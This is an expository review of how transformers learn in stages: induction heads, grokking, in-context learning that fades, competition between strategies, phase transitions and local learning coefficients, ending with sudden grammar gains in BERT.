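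The same study distinguishes induction heads from attention sinks, a pattern in which heads direct much of their attention to the very start of the input. In the two DCLM models, this pattern reached its halfway point only after 264 and 419 billion tokens. It formed gradually in one model and sharply in the other, so an abrupt change in attention during training doesn't have to involve induction heads.

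Forming induction heads sooner may not make a better model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the final loss does not consistently rise or fall when the heads form later.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, even though the heads formed abruptly. This suggests that a burst of especially repetitive text does not trigger the change. During the 100 steps in which the heads were emerging, influential samples from earlier or later in training worked as replacements for the original ones, and all of them did better than random samples.

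The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in that 100-step window. This fits a slow build-up better than a trigger in the data. But they masked samples only in that window, so the result doesn't show how much of the earlier data the heads needed.

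## Competing solutions: memorising, shortcuts and abilities that fade

In some experiments, a transformer's in-context learning appears, works well for a long time and then fades, although the training loss keeps falling. A later stage therefore doesn't always build on the one before it. Two different solutions can fit the same training data, and one may replace the other. In the best-known case, grokking, a general rule replaces memorised answers.

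### Grokking

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks. Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions in an addition task. The models soon answered all of the roughly 3,800 training questions correctly. Their accuracy on the other questions stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

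To apply the general rule, the model adds the angles that represent a and b, then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the difference between that sum and c's angle. The right answer always scores 1. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998, so the model adds the scores from its five main frequencies, which widens the gap.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During circuit formation, the network builds the general rule while still answering the training questions from memory. Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup, when the memorised part shrinks. Until then, the memorised part effectively adds noise on unseen questions.

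Circuit formation can take up most of the delay before a model generalises. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) tracks the same phases in a wider family of tasks that includes modular addition. In one run, the circuit formed between epochs 2,200 and 87,000, while training and test loss stayed flat. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, in five new runs, the circuit also became concentrated in fewer neurons during this delay, rather than in a later phase.

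Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, explains why the memorised part disappears. Once the model answers every training question confidently, the loss provides almost no gradient, and weight decay becomes the main influence on the weights. It favours whichever solution fits the data with smaller weights. That is usually the general rule, because memorising more examples takes larger weights and applying the same rule to them doesn't. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) therefore attributes grokking to a general circuit that is slower to learn but fits the data with smaller weights.

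Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, meaning methods such as weight decay that discourage complex solutions. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that the delay before the model generalises is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, so halving it should double the delay, although very strong decay disrupts training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that weight decay must pass a threshold for the frequency structure to form at all. Other researchers have argued that grokking can happen without explicit regularisation, because instabilities in the optimiser can have a similar effect.

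None of this can explain the plateaus in tasks such as the moving-window sum, where the model trains on new sequences at every step, so it has no answers to memorise and the training loss estimates the test loss. The training loss is enough to distinguish these plateaus from grokking. It is still high on these plateaus, where the gradient is small because the weights are near a saddle point. In grokking, the training loss is low and the gradient is small because the model has already solved the training questions.

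### Does memorising keep attention from learning?

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026) proposes that memorising delays the general rule by removing the signal that attention needs. The theory covers a transformer with one attention head followed by a feed-forward network. For modular addition, the input has five tokens (a start marker, *a*, a plus sign, *b* and an equals sign), and only the numbers *a* and *b* matter.

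At first, the feed-forward network memorises the training answers from a poorly focused mixture of the tokens. The loss falls almost to zero, which also limits the gradient on each attention score:

|gradient| ≤ 2L‖W‖√(2 × loss).

Here L measures how strongly the feed-forward network can react to a change in its input, and ‖W‖ is the size of the value weights. If both stay the same, reducing the loss from 1 to 0.0001 makes the largest possible gradient 100 times smaller. Weight decay then shrinks the feed-forward network until it can no longer hold the memorised answers. The loss rises slightly, attention receives a useful gradient again, and the model generalises once attention finds the right positions.

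If λ is the rate of weight decay, R the size of the weights after memorising and r the largest size at which the model can generalise, the wait is about

(2/λ) × ln(R/r).

The inequality behind this formula limits how large the weights can still be after a given time, so it gives an upper bound on the wait, although Hidajat and colleagues call it a lower bound. The formula is better treated as an estimate for weights that shrink through decay alone.

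In their experiments, the gradient on attention spiked during memorisation and then fell by orders of magnitude, and attention moved to the two numbers before test accuracy rose. They also controlled attention and the size of the feed-forward weights separately:

- With the weights held at a suitable size but attention forced onto the irrelevant tokens, test accuracy stayed at chance.
- With attention fixed on the two numbers but the weights left free, the model generalised only partly.
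- With both controlled, it generalised perfectly.

The first result is unsurprising, since a one-layer model that can't attend to a and b can't add them. The second is more informative because it shows that correct attention doesn't remove the effect of memorising. A penalty that pulled attention towards the right positions shortened the delay, which was roughly inversely proportional to the penalty's strength, but applying it requires knowing those positions in advance.

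Attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation even for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' input had only three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), so uniform attention would already give each number a third of the weight. Their models still took about 10,000 epochs to generalise. The theory seems more promising for tasks with a few relevant positions among many, but so far it covers only one layer, one head and relevant positions that never move. Its proof that the two conditions are sufficient also assumes that the feed-forward network finds the general solution once attention is right.

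### In-context learning that fades

In grokking, the more general solution comes last. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite order. Each input showed eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a query character. Three of the eight belonged to the query's class, so the model could copy their label. But each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also store the labels in its weights.

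To measure in-context learning, the researchers gave two classes the labels 0 and 1 at random, so stored labels were useless. Accuracy rose well above chance and then declined, while the training loss continued to fall and the model slowly got better at recalling labels without the context. Most of the runs lasted 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings had missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000, before in-context learning had peaked.

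Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. More classes slowed the decline, as did a moderately uneven distribution, with some classes much more common than others. Ordinary language has both features, which might be why nobody had seen the same decline in large language models. The most effective remedy was a penalty on large weights, which seemed to prevent the decline entirely over the period tested. As in grokking, the penalty appears to favour the general solution because that solution needs smaller weights. But too strong a penalty brought the decline back without increasing stored knowledge.

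### Strategies that help each other and compete

The later solution relied on both memory and the input. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, using two labelled characters per input. By the end of training, the model had memorised which label belonged to the query, but it could use this knowledge only if that label appeared somewhere in the input. When the two labels were swapped, the early model followed the swap, while the late model gave the label from training.

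Both strategies use the same second layer, which attends to a label and copies it to the output. The first layer's heads change, attending to the previous token while in-context learning dominates and later to the current token. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints from after the initial plateau hardly changed their behaviour, so the switch must come from the first layer.

Further experiments showed that the hybrid strategy helps in-context learning to appear. When labels changed in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given the second layer and output weights from a finished hybrid model. Those weights might have been left over from an earlier period of in-context learning, so the researchers also tried weights from a run whose data never permitted it. Weights taken about 10 to 32 million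 sequences into that run still helped, but earlier and later ones didn't.

A fully formed hybrid strategy has the opposite effect. When the researchers continued training late checkpoints from that run on data that allowed both strategies, in-context learning never appeared. It appeared and then faded when they started from early checkpoints.

The researchers reproduced this pattern with a small mathematical model in which each strategy is a product of three factors. The two strategies share two of these factors, and a penalty discourages their unshared factors from both being large. The in-context strategy is faster to learn, but the hybrid reaches a slightly lower loss. If that difference in loss is removed, the in-context strategy becomes permanent. In the transformer, the researchers made one context character identical to the query, because an exact match is easier to find than another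 character of the same class. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model either.

### Memorising processes instead of sequences

A model trained on fresh sequences can't memorise individual answers, but it can still memorise the processes that generate those sequences. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with ten states. Every training step used new sequences, all generated by a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains.

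A model can predict the next token by retrieval, working out which training chain probably produced the sequence and using that chain's stored probabilities. It can also predict by inference, estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either approach can use single-token or pair frequencies, which gives four strategies. Pair-based retrieval works best on the training chains, and pair-based inference works best on new ones.

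The models ended up using retrieval when trained on few chains and inference when trained on many. At intermediate numbers, they started with retrieval, moved to inference and slowly returned to retrieval. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps and later rose again. The loss on the training chains can look smooth during these changes. But when Park and colleagues described each checkpoint's predictions on the training chains as a mixture of the four strategies, the mixture predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall.

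Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, derive a formula for when the change back to memorising occurs. It compares a memorising predictor, which considers only the processes in the training set, with a generalising one, which considers every process the researchers could have drawn. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

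γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training processes. ΔK is its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate this by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and raising the compressed sizes to a fitted power. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence from training builds up. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalises, but the loss term may overtake it later.

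The two terms are equal at

N = (ΔK / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

More processes make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage in loss. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the generalising period four times as long. The measured periods did grow more than proportionally with the number of processes. If memorising hardly lowers the loss, the model might never switch to it in any realistic amount of training.

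With only three constants fitted to checkpoints from 11 runs, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very well in three kinds of task, including under conditions left out of the fit. This fit is strong evidence about the models' behaviour, but it doesn't show how the two strategies interact inside the network. The formula covers only two strategies and doesn't apply at the very start of training, when models behave like neither.

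The trade-off helps reconcile these results with grokking. The solution a model can learn fastest appears first, but the training objective determines which one lasts. In modular addition, memorising and the general rule both fit the training questions, and weight decay favours the general rule. With a finite set of processes, memorising achieves a lower training loss than the general solution, so it can be the one that lasts.

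The effect of model size is less clear. In Park and colleagues' task, quadrupling the width of the embeddings raised the number of chains needed for pair-based inference 16-fold, to 1,024. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found more memorising with wider feed-forward layers. But in their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues found that wider models kept in-context learning for longer, which they attribute to less competition for space in the network.

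### Shortcuts with nothing after them

Sometimes a model never replaces its early solution. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer on star-shaped graphs, in which k branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of connections and the node at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on that branch. It can't write down intermediate steps, so it has to trace the whole branch internally.

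The model first learned to name any one of the central node's k neighbours, which gives an accuracy of 1/k. It then either learned to trace the branch, and reached perfect accuracy, or memorised the training graphs. It learned to trace branches of three nodes for most values of k, but never branches of four, even with more layers, heads or width. With ten branches, it didn't even learn to name a neighbour.

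In the successful runs with three or more branches, the model concentrated its attention on the path from the target back to the centre. In the failed runs, that path received close to 1/k of the attention, where k is the number of branches, as it would if the model attended equally to all of them.

Models probably fail to learn the full strategy because, as in the parity task, a partly correct method doesn't improve the answer. The shortcut is a less likely cause, since the successful models learned it too. Earlier work found that small transformers could trace at least 15 steps when their training included shorter problems. Xu and colleagues also found that large language models trained only on six-step problems stayed at chance, although some trained on five-step problems could then solve problems with six, seven or eight steps. These models were evidently able to solve the longer problems,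 but those problems didn't provide enough signal to learn from.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, argue that shortcuts can suppress a deeper solution. Under softmax attention, the gradient on a token's score is proportional to the attention the token already receives. If a head scores a punctuation mark five units higher than it scores the relevant variable name, the name receives less than 1 per cent of the attention and a correspondingly small gradient. In a small transformer trained on artificial code, gradients for variable names stayed low at first and then rose sharply. This fits the argument, but gradients also stay weak for a long time in single-location regression, where no surface pattern competes with the solution.

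### Arithmetic from the wrong end

People usually add numbers from right to left, because each column may carry a digit to the next. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shattered Compositionality* that small transformers learned to add four numbers in the opposite order, starting with the thousands digit of the answer and ending with the units. They did so even when the training data listed the answer's digits in reverse, which should have made working from right to left easier.

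The statistics of the data explain this order. The leading digit of each number is correlated with the leading digit of the sum, but the units digit of any one number is no help in predicting the units digit of the sum unless the model has some information about the carry. For example, if the four units digits add up to less than ten and one of them is 8, the answer must end in 8 or 9. Learning a higher digit gives the model information about the carry from the column below, which makes the next digit easier to learn.

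To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed close to chance for hundreds of thousands of steps. The same happened when they kept the correct answers but excluded the thousands digit from the loss, so noisy labels weren't the cause. In that test, the model wrote the thousands digit last, so it couldn't read it while producing the others. Learning to predict the thousands digit must therefore have helped with the lower digits by changing the weights.

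Other skills interfered with each other. In a task that compared two four-digit numbers, the models first learned to compare the thousands digits. At about step 200, they began to learn when to answer "equal" and temporarily got worse at pairs that differed only in the thousands digit. When sorting, models sometimes combined digits from two inputs into a new number. These errors occurred in 6.6 per cent of cases when two digit positions implied opposite orders, as in 6589 and 6682, and in 3.6 per cent when they implied the same order.

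### Telling competition from succession

A loss curve with two drops is compatible with both competition and succession. Interventions are more informative because the two explanations predict different results.

| Test | If the later solution builds on the earlier one | If the two compete |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the signal for the earlier solution | The later one is delayed or never appears | The later one appears sooner |
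| Start with one solution fully formed | The other appears sooner | The other is delayed or never appears |
| Keep measuring the earlier ability | It remains | It gets worse, at least for a time |

Addition passes the first test for succession. The Markov-chain experiments suggest competition, because models learned pair frequencies sooner when single-token frequencies were useless, but those chains also had a stronger pair signal. Removing a signal usually changes the data in other ways, so it helps to combine this test with the others. In-context learning meets the third criterion for competition because it fades, and the second because late hybrid checkpoints fail to develop it.

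The answer can also differ between parts of one network. In the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, supplying only the second layer of the hybrid strategy made in-context learning appear sooner, but supplying the whole strategy prevented it from appearing. Testing layers separately therefore reveals more than testing the whole model.

Nobody has yet reported such a test for the path-finding task. A test could restrict the model's possible answers to the k first nodes, so that naming any neighbour no longer lowers the loss. If the model then learned to trace longer branches, the shortcut had been hindering that learning. The failed Alchemy runs, where the model may have got stuck on a rule based on neighbouring rewards, need a similar test with the query stone's reward hidden throughout training.

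## Are these phase transitions? Order parameters and loss geometry

Many researchers describe sudden gains in performance during training as phase transitions, because the replacement of one solution by another can look like a substance changing state. The term has a strict meaning in physics, and few studies of neural networks have shown that a jump meets it. The strongest cases are jumps that occur as the amount of training data varies, rather than during a single training run.

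### What physicists mean by the term

A phase is a range of conditions in which a system behaves broadly the same way, such as liquid water between its freezing and boiling points. Physicists vary a control parameter, here the temperature, and track an order parameter, a number that summarises the system's state, such as its density. At a phase transition, the order parameter jumps or suddenly starts to change. Strictly speaking, this happens only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system the change is always smooth, but a glass of water has about 10²⁵ molecules, so the smoothing is too slight to notice.

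*Phase Transitions in Attention* includes a primer on why larger systems change state more abruptly. In many large systems, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−Λ × energy), where Λ grows with the size of the system. If two states differ in energy by 0.01, the lower one is 2.7 times as likely as the other when Λ = 100, and 22,000 times as likely when Λ = 1,000. So when the control parameter gradually changes which state has the lower energy, the probability shifts from one state to the other gradually in a small system but almost at once in a huge one.

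Picture the energy as a curve with valleys, with the order parameter on the horizontal axis. The system usually sits in the deepest valley.

- **First-order transition.** The curve has two valleys, and the left one is deeper. As the control parameter changes, the right one sinks until it is the deeper of the two. The preferred state then jumps from left to right, skipping everything in between. The left valley still exists just after the jump, so a system can remain stuck there for a while.
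- **Second-order transition.** The curve has one valley, centred on zero. Its floor flattens and then bulges upwards in the middle, which leaves two valleys that gradually move apart. The order parameter grows continuously from zero, but there is a sharp point at which it starts to grow. Just before that point the floor is nearly flat, so the system fluctuates more than usual.
- **Crossover.** A single valley moves sideways quickly. The change may look steep, but it stays smooth however large the system is.

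A steep curve therefore doesn't establish a phase transition. The logistic curve in the two-weight model of sudden drops, for example, is smooth at every point. Its rise takes up a smaller share of the run when the starting weights are smaller, but the curve needn't get steeper as the network or the dataset grows. A better test is to repeat the experiment at several sizes and check whether the change gets sharper.

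Most machine-learning papers use "phase transition" more loosely, for any abrupt change. For example, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties of a model's hidden vectors at each layer: how distinct the vectors of different documents are, and in how many directions the vectors within one document vary. In eight trained models, the deeper layers stayed in one region of the resulting plot, while in most untrained networks they drifted away from it. In the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, the share of deep-layer measurements inside this region jumped from almost zero to a large majority between training steps 256 and 512.

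Song and colleagues interpret the jump as a phase transition. However, Pythia has no saved checkpoints between those two steps, so a smooth change over a hundred steps would look the same. Song and colleagues also drew the boundary between the two phases from their own measurements, and the training curve comes from one model. They expect the overlap between the phases to narrow in deeper networks, which, if true, would bring the claim closer to the strict definition.

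### A copying head with a true transition

The theory in *Phase Transitions in Attention* takes the large-system limit. It covers the first half of an induction head, in which each position copies the token before it. A network with one attention head receives sequences of random tokens and must output the previous token at every position.

The theory is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution over the network's weights, called the prior, and updates it according to how well each setting of the weights fits the training examples, which gives the posterior. The calculation gives the most probable attention pattern for a given number of examples. It doesn't model the course of training, so gradient descent may not find that pattern.

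Because the task treats all tokens and positions alike, two order parameters can describe the attention pattern. One measures how much the head attends to everything equally, and the other measures how much it attends to the previous token. The energy is the negative log posterior. It has a prior term, which favours simple patterns with small weights, and a data term, which favours correct predictions and matters more as the number of examples grows. The sequence length multiplied by a scaling factor, which must also be large, plays the role of Λ.

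With linear attention, the energy stays the same if both order parameters change sign. When there is little data, its only minimum is at zero, and the network ignores the context. With more data, the network goes through a second-order transition, and the head begins to attend equally to all positions. This happens at about 23 examples in the paper's theory and about 100 in its experiments. At roughly 300 to 400 examples, equal attention gives way to copying. This later change is a crossover because the order parameters have already settled on one of the two choices of sign, so there is no symmetry left to break.

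Softmax attention can't give zero weight to the whole context because its weights always add up to one. Attention starts out equal, and only the copying strength can vary. The energy has one minimum at weak copying and another at strong copying. At about 300 examples, the strong-copying minimum becomes the deeper one, and the preferred pattern jumps to it in a first-order transition.

To compare the theory with ordinary training, the researchers used Adam to train separate networks on different numbers of examples, then measured the order parameters after training. They also used a sampling method that adds noise to each gradient step so that the weights approximately follow the posterior. Both sets of results closely matched the predicted curves, apart from large fluctuations in the sampled networks near the crossover. The formula for the softmax threshold also predicted where the loss would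 drop for other sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, which is less likely to happen by chance than a match at one setting.

This agreement is expected in theory because, when the scaling factor is large, finding the peak of the posterior corresponds to minimising the loss by gradient flow with weight decay. But gradient descent can stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest, so the researchers trained several networks for each dataset size and reported only those that reached the lowest one. All the softmax networks did, so this selection affects only the results for linear attention. The softmax result is slightly surprising, since a first-order transition leaves the old minimum in place and some runs might have got stuck there.

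The transition occurs as the amount of data varies, so the result doesn't show that attention changes abruptly at a particular step within one training run. The order parameters also don't follow the steepest path down the energy curve during training, because gradient descent updates the weights, which changes the attention pattern only indirectly.

The same distinction applies to warning signs. The researchers argue that growing fluctuations precede the second-order transition in linear attention, but that the softmax jump gives no advance signal. Softmax networks trained on slightly too little data therefore needn't show any sign of copying, though progress measures could still rise during a plateau in a single run. The theory covers only very wide networks with one layer, one head and strong regularisation, and the researchers leave open whether the transition would be of the same type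 in a complete induction head.

### Percolation in a hidden graph

In the second theory, the transition takes place in the structure of the data. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained a transformer on an artificial language with a grammar and a hidden graph. The graph links 900 entities to 18,000 properties, both divided equally among ten classes. An entity can have properties only from its own class; for example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. Most of the training examples were ordinary sentences. In the rest, the model had to put scrambled words in order or write a sentence containing given words. The model received new examples at every step, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data.

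The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and it soon improved at unscrambling sentences that required only this knowledge and the grammar. Descriptive properties, such as "tall", took longer. Accuracy on these stayed slightly above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes until around step 10,000. It then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, eventually reaching 30 to 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorised pairs could account for at most 20 per cent, and conclude that the model was working out which other pairs are valid.

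To explain the late start, they use percolation theory, the study of when scattered links join into a large network. Suppose the model has seen "man" with "walk" and "stoic", and "lawyer" only with "walk". The shared property connects the two entities, so the model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. Each new pair in the training data adds a link to a graph of entities and properties. With few links, the graph consists of many small clusters, and such inferences rarely reach far. Past a threshold, a large share of the graph joins into one cluster.

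If the links appear at random, the threshold is about

√(number of entities × number of properties) links.

For this language, the percolation threshold is about 4,000 of the 16.2 million conceivable pairs. Percolation is a true second-order transition in the limit of a large graph. Below the threshold, the largest cluster is a negligible share of the graph, and above it that share grows continuously from zero.

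The theory predicts that when the number of entities is fixed, the step at which the model starts to improve grows with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double it. The theory doesn't predict the exact step. Consistent with this scaling, when the researchers divided the number of steps by this square root, the accuracy curves for descriptive properties began to rise at the same point.

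Unscrambling doesn't fit as well. For sentences with descriptive properties, the wait grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties made the wait eight times as long. With 1,800 entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for descriptive accuracy remained 0.5. Lubana and colleagues can't explain the larger exponents, but suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with other things the model is learning.

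The match for descriptive accuracy is good evidence that the wait depends on how well connected the data is. It is weaker evidence that the transformer undergoes a phase transition, because the sharp threshold is a property of the graph. A network could take much longer to use the connections, and another mechanism could produce a square root. A more direct test would keep the number of training pairs fixed but arrange them to form either one large cluster or only small ones. If percolation is the explanation, the model should generalise widely only with the first arrangement.

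### Fit, complexity and the local learning coefficient

Both theories depend on a particular task. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory is more general. It applies to models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings produce the same predictions. Its central idea is that a solution is simpler if the weights around it can vary in more ways without raising the loss.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how flat the loss is around a solution. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, with an additional logarithmic factor in some cases. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, and dividing ε by four divides the volume by four. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, which is much flatter near the minimum, λ is ½, and dividing ε by four only halves the volume.

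In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, each weight adds ½ to λ, so λ is half the number of weights. A weight that has no effect adds nothing. In the two-weight model, the loss is zero wherever uv = s, so the weights can move along a curve without affecting the predictions. Only one direction changes the loss, so λ is ½ instead of 1. λ doesn't depend on steepness, so a loss of 100w² has the same λ as a loss of w², although its valley is much narrower.

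The theory uses λ to predict which solution the posterior prefers. With n training examples, each region of weights has a free energy of approximately

F = n × loss + λ ln n,

and the posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest value. For example, suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.45 and λ = 30.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred solution |
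|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 657 | A |
| 3,230 | 1,696 | 1,696 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,776 | B |

With few examples, the simpler solution is preferred despite its higher loss. As the number of examples n grows, the loss term grows faster than the logarithmic term, so the more complex solution becomes preferred. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for when a model returns to memorising describes a similar trade-off.

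Researchers in this field call the switch a Bayesian phase transition. It resembles a first-order transition because one region overtakes another, but it isn't perfectly sharp when the number of examples is finite. Here, the odds move from ten to one in favour of A to ten to one in favour of B over about 100 examples, which is abrupt compared with 3,230 examples but still smooth.

### A Bayesian switch that training misses

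Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested whether these switches also occur in gradient descent. Their network, which is not a transformer, compresses six numbers, only one of them non-zero, into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. We can picture the weights for each input as an arrow in a plane. In good solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon, so a pentagon represents five of the inputs and a hexagon represents all six.

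| Solution | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The hexagon fits better but is more complex, because three more weights need particular values. The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. In samples drawn from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

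They also trained networks with stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, past the threshold. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values for known polygon solutions, and the estimated λ usually rose as the loss fell. However, they didn't observe a run moving from the pentagon to the hexagon. The posterior can favour a distant solution, but gradient descent has to reach it through small changes to the weights. If the two regions are far apart or a ridge of high loss separates them, a training run may stay where it is.

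Chen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that the transitions seen in training have counterparts in the posterior, but a transition in the posterior need not occur in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the observed transitions and is inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is correct, the theory can't predict when a transition will occur in training, because n counts examples, not training steps.

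### Finding stages without knowing the task

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used λ to look for stages in the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 weights and was trained to do linear regression on examples in its input.

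Nobody can calculate λ exactly for such models, so the researchers estimated it at each checkpoint. They took noisy gradient steps from the checkpoint, with a penalty that grew with distance to keep the weights nearby. If the average loss over these steps is only slightly higher than at the checkpoint, the loss surface is flat in many directions and the estimate is low.

They then marked a boundary wherever the curve of estimated λ levelled off, and treated the stretches between boundaries as stages. A stage defined this way needn't contain a rise in accuracy and a plateau. After dividing the runs, the researchers looked for other changes within each stage.

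| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow each token |
| Language | 900–6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common longer sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| Language | After 17,000 | No major change found |
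| Regression | 0–1,000 | The model learned to predict the average answer, zero, whatever the context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | It learned to use the examples in its input |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | It got worse at in-context learning with unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The loss of weights spread to earlier layers |
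| Regression | After 320,000 | No major change found |

The first stages fit the pattern from other tasks, in which a model learns a simple rule that ignores most of the context before it learns to use the context well. The estimate can also reveal changes that don't appear in the loss curve. Unlike progress measures that require the finished circuit, it can do this without any knowledge of the solution. But it shows only that something has changed, and researchers still have to find out what.

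The estimated λ fell, rather than rose, while the language model's previous-token heads were beginning to form and during the third and fourth stages of the regression model. In regression, this may be because the model came to rely on fewer weights. The usual free-energy account and theories in which training passes from saddle to saddle both describe moves to solutions with lower loss and greater complexity. A fall in λ at the same loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that these stages still lack a full explanation.

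### How reliable are the boundaries?

The theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The noisy steps can then lead downhill to a better solution, which distorts the estimate. A stronger pull towards the checkpoint prevents this, but makes the result depend on the strength of the pull. The estimate also explodes if the steps are too large and doesn't settle if they are too small. In the polygon experiments, some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient, but they were still in the correct order.

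Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings by trying many combinations, and found that batch size and the amount of sampling data made little difference once there was enough data. Their estimates were stable throughout training, but there is no theory yet of what the method measures away from a minimum. It seems safer to rely on the shape of the curve than on individual values.

Marking the boundaries also involves judgement. The result depends on how often the researchers saved checkpoints, how much they smoothed the curve, how flat it had to be to count as level, and whether they measured its slope against training time or the logarithm of training time. Once they had made these choices, a program could find the boundaries. It found the same five stages in all five runs of the regression model, each with a different seed. The language model's first four stages also appeared with all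 five seeds, but with three of the seeds the last stage split further.

This consistency makes it unlikely that the main boundaries are just noise. It is less certain that they mark the most important changes, because the researchers drew the boundaries first, then searched for matching changes, and found none in two of the ten stages. According to the paper's title, degeneracy, the flatness that λ measures, "drives" the stages, but the experiments show only that the two change together. New circuits could alter the loss surface, or the loss surface could determine which circuits form. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the degeneracy directly, for example by adding redundant weights, and check whether the stages shift as the theory predicts.

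## Sudden capability gains in large language models

The best evidence for sudden gains in language models comes from single training runs, where researchers can track one network across checkpoints. The most famous claims are about jumps in ability between smaller and larger models, and some of those jumps result from how researchers score the answers. Both kinds of jump matter for safety because developers test models only at intervals and could miss the start of a rapid change.

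### Grammar in BERT

Induction heads form abruptly during language-model training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes another abrupt change in BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden tokens, about 15 per cent of the text, from the words on both sides.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When the model fills in "nests" in "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly". The researchers measured this syntactic attention as the share of words for which attention picks out the right grammatical partner. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

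In all three training runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply later in the drop.

To test whether the grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention to grammatical partners).

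A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The researchers compared the models after 100,000 training steps, including on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which they trained each model a little further.

| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | BLiMP score | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
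| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, syntactic attention did not spike and grammatical ability did not jump. This is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone. However, the penalised model still scored well above chance, so it learned a good deal of grammar some other way. The penalty also draws attention away from some of the most informative words in a sentence, so part of the drop in performance may have little to do with grammar. Across runs without the penalty that differed only in random seed, models with more syntactic attention weren't more capable.

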